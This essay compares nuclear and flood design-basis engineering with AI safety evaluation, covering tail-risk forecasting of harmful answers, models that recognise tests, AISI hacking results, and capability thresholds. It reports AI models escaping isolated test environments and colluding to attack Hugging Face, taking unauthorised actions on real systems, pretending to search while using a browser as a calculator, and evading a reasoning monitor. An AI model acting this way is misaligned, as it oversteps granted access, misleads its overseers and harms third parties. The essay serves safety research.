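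Some of the newer safety rules apply whatever causes an accident. The American orders of 2012 and the European stress tests started from the loss of power and cooling, which an earthquake, a flood or a fire could produce. The war in Ukraine has tested this approach. The Zaporizhzhia plant has repeatedly lost all outside power, once for about a month in September and October 2025. In June 2023 the destruction of a dam drained the reservoir that had supplied its cooling water. The stress tests had not covered war, but they had covered both kinds of loss. Diesel generators and newly dug wells kept the fuel cool. This is only moderate evidence for the approach, because the reactors had been shut down for long periods and needed far less cooling than running reactors.

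The choice of which functions to assume lost also comes from past accidents. The FLEX strategies assume that the reactor shuts down successfully and that enough trained people are available. Delivering off-site equipment and evacuating residents also depend on transport. When a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Japan's Noto Peninsula in January 2024, it blocked many of the roads that residents near the Shika nuclear plant would have used to evacuate. The plant's two reactors had been shut since 2011, so nobody had to use the evacuation plan.

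## Estimating rare AI failures from test results

AI developers also have to judge rare events from records that probably contain none. Before releasing a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, a developer tests it on a set of prompts (typed requests) and counts the failures, such as answers that would help someone make a weapon. Test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of prompts, as Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), but models in use process billions a day.

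The 3/n bound applies to a test with no failures just as it does to a century with no flood.

| Prompts tested without a failure | Highest failure rate still open (95% bound) | Failures in a billion prompts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 330 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 330 million | 3 |

An AI test is much smaller relative to the use it must predict than the record used to design a sea wall. A 100-year gauge record is longer than the 40-year life of the plant behind the wall, whereas a test of 1,000 prompts may be a million times smaller than a single day's use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in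 real use would contain about 100.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that gets a safe answer in a test might still have a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful one. Measuring this chance gives developers information about the risk of failure even when every test answer is safe, much as a tide gauge records how high the sea rose in years when it stayed below the sea wall.

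Their forecast has five steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the fraction of all prompts that would score higher, and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the worst of n prompts, set S to 1/n and solve for the score: ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
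5. Convert the score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The conversion in step 2 maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. One in a million becomes −2.6, 1% becomes −1.5 and 90% becomes 2.3. The forecast stays between 0 and 1 however far the analyst extrapolates.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line shows one prompt in 100 scoring above −2.6 and one in 1,000 scoring above −2.2. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then adds 0.4 to the score that one prompt is expected to exceed.

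| Number of prompts | Score of the worst prompt | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | −2.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.8 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 10 million | −0.6 | 16% |
| 1 billion | 0.2 | 44% |

No prompt in this test had even a 1-in-1,000 chance of a harmful answer, yet the forecast is that a billion prompts would include one that gets a harmful answer nearly half the time. That rate depends on the slope, and would be 22% with steps of 0.3 or 64% with steps of 0.5.

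In extreme value theory, the straight line is the Gumbel case, where the shape parameter ξ is zero. Jones and colleagues assume this value in advance, as many flood analysts do. They justify it partly by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the average error falls steadily as the logarithm of computing power grows. The analogy is a reason to try a straight line, but only tests can show whether real scores follow one.

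### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used another model to write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the prompts into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000, which represented real use. In most experiments, they measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which they could calculate from its word probabilities without generating thousands of answers. They compared the straight line with a simpler method, a log-normal curve fitted to the whole test set.

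The table gives the typical factor by which each method missed.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 6–7 | 2,000–11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer across all prompts | 20 | 300 |

The straight line's forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The typical error was a factor of 50, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average difference between forecast and actual probability was below 0.02.

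The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate makes a model look safer than it is. The straight line underestimated the worst prompt in 34% of cases and the log-normal curve in 72%. The log-normal curve is fitted to the whole test set, so ordinary prompts dominate it, just as ordinary winter floods dominated the fit on the Ahr. The straight line uses only the ten highest scores, which describe the tail better but are so few that the fit is noisy. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the straight line's typical error about fivefold but hardly improved the log-normal curve.

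In a smaller experiment, researchers generated complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting such instructions.

Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about 1,000 times the number of test prompts, and they expect the line to hold for billions of prompts. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The Dutch engineers who estimated a 10,000-year sea level from a century of readings extrapolated by a factor of 100.

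### Measuring the chance of a harmful answer

The forecast needs accurate elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of computation to measure when harmful answers are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them into complying. They compared sampling one answer per request with sampling 10,000.

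| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models looked safe after one try. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had identical results at that stage and clearly different ones later.

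Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling* to avoid generating 10,000 answers for every request. They alter the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt, to make harmful answers more common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each such answer is 2,000 times less likely under the original. In 500 tries, about 100 answers will be harmful, so the estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is about 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably give no harmful answers in 500 tries.

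The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than brute-force sampling to produce matching estimates. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models, and depends on another AI model to identify harmful answers. The experiments covered only single exchanges with models that do not reason at length before answering.

An accurate probability for one prompt can be a poor estimate for a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Some rewordings changed the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, rewording raised the chance from about 1 in a million to 19%.

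They also used 30% of the reworded prompts to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. This was much easier than forecasting real use, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both.

### Prompts from real users

For each substance, Jones and colleagues' prompts all came from one set of instructions, so they were fairly alike. Real users send a mixture. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the straight-line forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations, and scored each prompt by the chance that the model's answer began with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest scores for all eleven models they tested.

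They identify two assumptions that can fail. The tail may not be straight on the chosen scale, which can make the forecast too high or too low. Or the test may lack a rare kind of prompt that is especially dangerous, which makes the forecast too low. A similar problem arises on a coast where winter storms fill the flood record but a rare cyclone causes the worst flood. If one prompt in 100,000 is of the dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including any, while a billion prompts in use would include about 10,000. Adding more ordinary prompts to the test would not correct the forecast.

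Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model to make its tail easier to forecast. Engineers cannot change the sea in this way. In two simple settings, retraining cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 (a game in which a model must keep a password secret) and about 14 (a maze with traps). But the training data must include some of the rare cases, so a developer cannot use this method for a danger that is missing from the data.

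Developers can also test a model on prompts from real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes past conversations from users who allow it, removes identifying details, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Another model counts how often the new answers show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI repeats the count on the new model's real conversations to check the forecast.

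In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026), Williams and colleagues report that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers can reduce.

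Even with 1.3 million conversations from four releases, OpenAI does not expect to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Newer methods search for rarer failures directly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues keep the prompts that produced the worst answers, generate similar prompts, and repeat. If each round keeps the worst tenth, prompts that pass four rounds represent about 1 in 10,000 of the original set. The method can produce an estimate from as few as 200 answers, without access to the model's internals. But the original prompts are sequences of randomly chosen words, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use. They tested only for excessively long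 and repetitive answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a similar search to a model's internal activations.

| Method | What it can estimate | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test with no failures | An upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate | Where below that limit the rate lies |
| Straight-line forecast | The worst prompt among up to about 1,000 times as many similar prompts | Dangerous kinds of prompt absent from the test |
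| Importance sampling | The chance of a harmful answer to a given prompt | How often users will send that prompt |
| Replayed conversations | Rates of misbehaviour above about 1 in 200,000 messages | Rarer failures and new uses |
| Search in stages | Rare failures within an artificial set of prompts | The failure rate in real use |

### Attackers, and models that recognise a test

All these estimates depend on where the prompts come from, and an attacker can change that. Suppose one prompt in 10 million defeats a model's safeguards. Ordinary users would send about 100 such prompts in every billion. An attacker who finds one can send it thousands of times and share it with others, so the number of failures no longer depends on how rare the prompt was. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers, but real attackers do, and they can automate the search. In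 February 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, announced an automated technique that finds prompts able to defeat even the best-defended systems.

To assess the risk from determined attackers, a developer therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to find a prompt that makes the model fail. The failure rate on ordinary prompts does not measure that effort, although Angell and colleagues' results suggest that simple rewording and repetition can be enough against weakly defended models.

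A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, like a gauge that reads low whenever an engineer checks it. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed conversations. Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions, made many of the conventional tests easy to recognise.

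The 3/n bound fails if a model behaves better when it recognises a test, though the ability to recognise tests does not prove that it does. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 real prompts, but recognises 99% of test prompts and never misbehaves on those. A test of 10,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of finding no failures, and the bound would then put the failure rate below 1 in 3,300, less than a third of its true value. A longer test that also found no failures would lower the bound and make it more misleading. Replaying real conversations is a better remedy, at least for behaviour common enough to appear in them.

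### When a new model arrives

A tide record gradually becomes less useful as the sea rises or the coast changes, but a test record describes one model, which developers may replace within months.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a hacking test on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network that the institute had built. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. Two newer OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, GPT-6 Astra on all 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

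The models worked without human help, starting with a connection to the network but no login details. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists conditions that made their task easier than an attack on a well-defended company:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to alarms.
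- One set of Windows security features was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected systems directly.

The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. These conditions make the result weak evidence about how a real company would fare. It is better evidence of how the three models differ, if they all faced the same conditions.

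GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on this network, so its success rate there is above 78%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 1,000 times in a row, the 3/n bound would have correctly put Sol's success rate below 0.3%, but it would have been useless for predicting how often its successors would succeed.

One reason for such a sudden change is that an attack on a network requires many steps. An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, had 32. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete all 32 in a row in 3% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it will do so in 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a modest improvement can produce a cliff-edge effect. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting finished attacks. AISI reported that when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first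 model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, the next best model was already completing 16 steps on average.

Other tests show a less abrupt change. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI security, compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

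Testers can try to extrapolate from one model to the next, but the trend may change. AISI measures hacking tasks by how long they take human experts, and estimates the length of task that models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Later models exceeded the faster trend.

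Some kinds of test record stay useful for longer. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ordinary conversations. Assuming the previous model's rates worked about as well overall. The simulation did better mainly for behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half. A developer cannot know in advance which behaviours will change that much, and a new model can introduce misbehaviour that nobody had been counting, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking.

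Developers therefore need to repeat their tests for each model, and harder tests take time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, and both of the newer models broke into it the first time the institute tested them.

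## Whether AI safeguards can have a design basis

A design basis for AI safeguards would state what the safeguards around a model must withstand, whereas tests of the model estimate how often it fails and how much it can do. The design basis would have to set the boundary of the system, the events and attackers to plan for, the criterion for passing, the margin above that criterion, and what should happen in an event worse than those planned for.

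The first difficulty is deciding what the design basis should cover. Drawing on long experience with critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings, because that is where the harm happens. The American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself. A general-purpose language model has no fixed surroundings, since the same model may draft letters in one office and control equipment in another. A design basis is therefore easier to write for one safeguard in one setting than for the model itself.

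### A draft for one safeguard

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it can break into computer networks. To measure its full ability, they often switch off the safeguards that normally block this and rely on isolating the test network from the internet. The table gives a draft design basis for that isolation; entries marked "Open" are ones nobody can fill in yet.

| Entry | Draft | Status |
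|---|---|---|
| System boundary | Test machines, software they share with other systems, the contractor's network, staff who watch the logs | Ready |
| Events | A connection that someone leaves open by mistake; a flaw in the shared software; a task that the model cannot finish by the intended route | Partly open: nobody can show that the list is complete |
| Attacker | The model under test, running for 48 hours in 1,000 copies | Partly open: hours and copies are easy to set, but skill is not |
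| Pass criterion | Nothing the model sends reaches a machine outside the boundary | Ready |
| Tolerable failure rate | One escape in … test runs | Open: no agreed rate, and no way to confirm a very low one by testing |
| Margin | The isolation also holds against a model … times as capable | Open: no common unit for capability and isolation |
| Beyond the design basis | A separate monitor cuts all connections within a minute, and the developer warns the owner of any system the model reached | Partly open: nobody knows how much harm a model could do in that minute |

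The designer of a sea wall measures both the sea and the wall in metres, so half a metre of margin has a clear meaning. For hacking, the nearest equivalent to metres is AISI's measure of how long human experts would need for the tasks a model can complete. But a barrier that has held against a model capable of 10-hour tasks may not hold against one capable of 20-hour tasks, and nobody has a fragility curve for such a barrier.

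The failure rate is hard to prove. If a developer makes 100,000 test runs a year and adopts the nuclear target of one failure in 10,000 years, the isolation may fail only once in a billion runs. By the 3/n bound, confirming this would take three billion runs without an escape, or 30,000 years of testing.

An argument based on how the network is built would be much stronger. Bloomfield and Rushby compare two ways of answering the fear that a power reactor might explode like a bomb. One is to calculate that a melting core is very unlikely to reach the necessary arrangement. The other is to point out that the core does not contain enough fissile material, so no frequency estimate is needed. A test machine with no cable or radio link to the outside world would offer the same kind of assurance. However, large models usually run in shared data centres, so their isolation tends to depend on software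 settings.

### Isolation that failed in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, from one another. About 1,200 of the agents communicated anyway and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

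The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told its models they had no internet access. The models did have access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner whose test environment it was using, knew. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents, covering seven test runs and four models, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from January 2026, but the company did not find it until August.

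Each company's design basis in effect assumed that nothing a model did during a test could reach a real system, and events exceeded that basis. Anthropic had run the tests without its usual safeguards, a practice it describes as safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The other protections were off or weak because the isolation seemed to make them unnecessary.

OpenAI's models overcame a barrier that existed, much as a flood overtops a wall, and a stronger barrier would have helped. In Anthropic's tests, part of the barrier was missing, which is closer to the protective door that workers left open at Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi. Somebody needed to check the connection before the test began.

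A further incident falls outside the comparison because nobody had assumed isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by AISI in which the testers had deliberately given it access. Covering this incident would have required a design basis for the model's conduct rather than for its isolation.

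In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. After further investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Both explanations can be true, since the models' judgment is a second safeguard that matters only once isolation has failed. Anthropic had not anticipated the incidents in its tests before release, and it thinks it likely that other gaps remain.

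### Does the list of events have to be complete?

Bloomfield and Rushby present design-basis events as a systematic way to deal with endless possibilities. The analyst chooses justified worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, and a system that survives them should survive anything milder. They acknowledge that judging what is credible is hard. They also doubt that anyone can list enough events for AI, because the events can vary in so many ways.

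One reason for this doubt is that AI failures often cannot be ranked by severity, so protecting against a worst case does not guarantee protection against the rest. A wall that stops a 10-metre wave will also stop a 9-metre one, but a filter that blocks an openly dangerous request may still let through a mild rewording of it. Angell and colleagues' rewordings had a similar effect on the models themselves.

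Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, go further and call a finite list unworkable for today's models. They give three reasons. The models are too poorly understood and too widely used for developers to settle on a stable set of credible accidents. A model can find ways around a safety rule, so even a well-defined boundary may not hold. Some dangers, such as losing control of a model, are impossible to test directly.

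Touzet and colleagues nevertheless want fixed worst-case tests as well as estimates of probability, because they found both in all five industries they reviewed: nuclear power, aviation, finance, cybersecurity and submarines. The balance between the two varies by industry. The US Navy certifies submarine hulls only on evidence that inspectors can verify, which excludes estimates of probability, while banks rely mainly on probabilities and use fixed stress tests as a backstop. For AI, Touzet and colleagues put their hope in research on designs that developers could prove safe.

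They also argue that some harms are so severe that their probability "must be zero". No deterministic analysis can establish that, because it covers only the events it lists. Fukushima Daiichi had passed such an analysis for the tsunamis on its list. A mathematical proof likewise holds only under its assumptions. For example, a proof that a program never opens a connection would not have helped if a contractor had connected the wrong machine.

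The disagreement is partly about whether a list is meant to guarantee safety or to set a minimum standard. An incomplete list cannot guarantee safety, but it can still be a demanding minimum. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a minimal standard under which safeguards must stop a designated set of widely available *jailbreaks*, techniques that get a model to answer forbidden requests. Several leading models do not yet meet it, so the list is useful even if it is incomplete, although a model that passes may still fail against an unlisted jailbreak.

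Bloomfield and Rushby account for the missing events by distinguishing resilience within the design basis from resilience beyond it. Engineers can usually achieve the first with spare components and fault tolerance. The second has to cover both threats that people knew about but dismissed and threats that nobody had thought of. The Jogan tsunami and the open internet connection were both dismissed threats, a kind that better procedures can reduce. To handle unknown threats, a system needs varied parts, spare resources and a way to recover, which can make it more expensive and less efficient in ordinary use. Recovery isn't always possible, because nobody can take back a leaked secret.

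### Estimating probabilities in wide bands

Where a list is inadequate, analysts can try to estimate the whole range of risks instead. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) modify a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors examine a model's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Because there are few or no past events to count, they estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

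Touzet and colleagues describe the calculation for misuse as a product of three probabilities: that the model has the dangerous ability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If assessors can place each factor only within a tenfold band, the highest possible product is 1,000 times the lowest. Estimates that wide can still rank two dangers whose probabilities differ greatly, but they cannot show that a safeguard meets a target of 1 in 10,000. Writing down the assumptions may be more useful than calculating the product. An assessor who had to record "the test network has no internet access" might have asked who had checked it.

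### Building safety in before the tests

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers use the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Much of the AI work relies mainly on tests at the time of release. They write that an aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test.

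This criticism applies directly to a design basis, which engineers are supposed to set before they build. An AI developer usually trains a model, finds out what it can do, and then decides which safeguards it needs. But a developer can decide on some safeguards before the model exists, such as how to isolate a test network or what information to leave out of the training data.

Feakins and colleagues also ask which hazards count and who decides. One influential framework defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that size. Advanced AI lacks the kind of standards from which engineers in other industries can derive detailed requirements.

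Bloomfield and Rushby are less hopeful about mathematical proof than Touzet and colleagues, because such methods have struggled with software much simpler than a large neural network. The two views are easier to reconcile for the equipment around a model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend *guards*, simple and thoroughly checked components that monitor a complicated one and stop it when it leaves a safe range. A program that decides which messages may leave a network is ordinary software, so engineers can verify it without understanding the model.

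### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain abilities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such thresholds as "predefined notions of risk that indicate when additional action is warranted". According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), one of Anthropic's thresholds in September 2025 was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* starts from specific catastrophic outcomes, and the scenarios that could lead to them, in chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control.

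A threshold of this kind is like a rule that every town above a certain size must have a dike. It determines when protection is necessary, but not how high the dike should be. Anthropic's 2025 framework came closer to a design basis. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) shows that it required safeguards against misuse and theft of the model by "non-state adversaries". That term covers everyone from a lone amateur to a large criminal group, so an engineer would also need to know the adversaries' numbers, skill, money and time.

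Feakins and colleagues compare these company levels with the *safety integrity levels* of industrial equipment. A risk assessment determines how much the equipment's risk must fall, and the level sets how reliable the safeguard must be. Under the international standard, a level 3 safeguard that operates on demand may fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands. An AI level would need a similar figure before anyone could test a safeguard against it.

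The required protection may also depend on competitors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) contrasts fixed baselines for judging risk with moving ones. A fixed baseline is clear but can put a careful company at a disadvantage, while a moving one responds to events but can lead to "risk creep". In its 2025 framework, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

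This is partly reasonable, because one company's filter prevents little harm if attackers can use another company's model. But a plant's owner is not allowed to lower a sea wall because the plant next door has a low one. If several companies reason this way, each can call its own contribution small while the total grows.

A regulator could break this circle by setting one level for all of them. Özcan, in *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, finds that government agencies commonly set the acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and that outside inspectors check compliance. In AI, companies mostly set and check their own conditions. The missing failure rate in the draft table is therefore partly a political problem that better measurement would not solve.

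### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, and critics often reply that the two are too different. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from one for the other. These works list differences such as AI's intangible software, its speed of development, the leading role of private companies and the lack of agreement about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison can still supply concepts, warnings and bold proposals, and that finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Most of the differences in the review bear on treaties and inspections, while a design basis depends on other properties of the hazard.

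Physics limits the load on a dam or a reactor. The length of a fault limits the size of an earthquake, and shallow water limits the height of waves by making them break. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineered systems follow unchanging physical laws, while the way an AI system makes decisions is opaque and can change. Nobody knows of a comparable limit on what a future model could do. The contrast is weaker in practice, because before 2011 seismologists underestimated the largest earthquake the Japan Trench could produce. Even when engineers cannot limit a model's skill, they can also limit what it can reach, for example by removing a connection.

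The hazard also changes with each model, though it does not always grow. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real systems. European nuclear plants are reassessed every ten years, which would be too slow for AI. Safeguards would have to be reassessed for each new model, and a developer could specify in the design basis the most capable model that a given isolation setup is approved for.

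### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a flood, an attacker searches for the weakest point in a defense, and so may an AI model that is trying to finish a task. Security engineers already address this with a *design-basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a security system must be able to defeat. Bloomfield and Rushby treat it as the counterpart of a design-basis event. American nuclear plants must be able to defeat a well-trained armed group that may have vehicles, explosives and help from an insider. The NRC made the design-basis threat more severe after the attacks of September 2001, and a 2005 law required it to stage mock attacks at least every three years. Another rule excuses plant owners from defending against an enemy state, which leaves that task to the government.

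A design basis for an AI safeguard needs a stated attacker, a realistic exercise to test the safeguard against that attacker, and someone responsible for anything worse. The hazard does not have to be passive or have a known frequency. For example, a developer could specify a team of five experts with a month and $100,000, and hire such teams to attack the safeguard.

The method works less well for software. People who attack a power plant have to come in person and seldom get a second try, but attacks on a chatbot are easy to repeat and share. If 20 hired teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on a team's chance of success is still 14%. Even if the true chance is only 1%, 100 real teams would have a 63% chance of at least one success, which the rest could then copy. The design basis would have to cover how quickly the developer notices and closes a gap, as well as how hard the gap is to find.

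### Safeguards that fail together

Layers of AI safeguards are also open to common-cause failure. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume components will fail independently, even when separate teams build them. Anthropic found an example when it replayed its incidents to new monitors. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model's restraint had failed because it mistakenly concluded that its surroundings were simulated, and its reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion.

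Other layers did not share the weakness. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on one released model would have stopped all three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Replaying a known failure against every layer is an easy way to look for common causes, but it works only for failures that have already been recorded. Nuclear engineers have no equivalent, since they cannot repeat a tsunami at a plant.

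### A substitute for the sand

Geologists could lengthen the record at Sendai because earlier tsunamis had left sand there, whether or not anyone saw them. AI has no comparable record from before the first models. The nearest substitute is the stored transcript, a log of what a model wrote and did. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of runs that contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case of similar severity.

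Like a survey of old sediments, the search found an event that nobody had noticed at the time, and its first pass missed one. Three incidents in 141,006 runs suggest a rate of about 1 in 47,000, with a 95% interval from 1 in 227,000 to 1 in 16,000. The top of that interval is about 14 times the bottom, as it was for the three sand layers on the Sendai Plain. The interval also assumes that every run had the same chance of an incident. The runs involved different models and exercises, so the average rate may not hold for any one model or exercise. The transcripts add many runs to the record, but they go back a few years at most.

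Developers could start to build a better record. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major companies. Records of how a model behaved will lose value when the next model replaces it, but records of connections that someone left open by mistake should stay useful longer, because networks and the people who run them change more slowly than models do.
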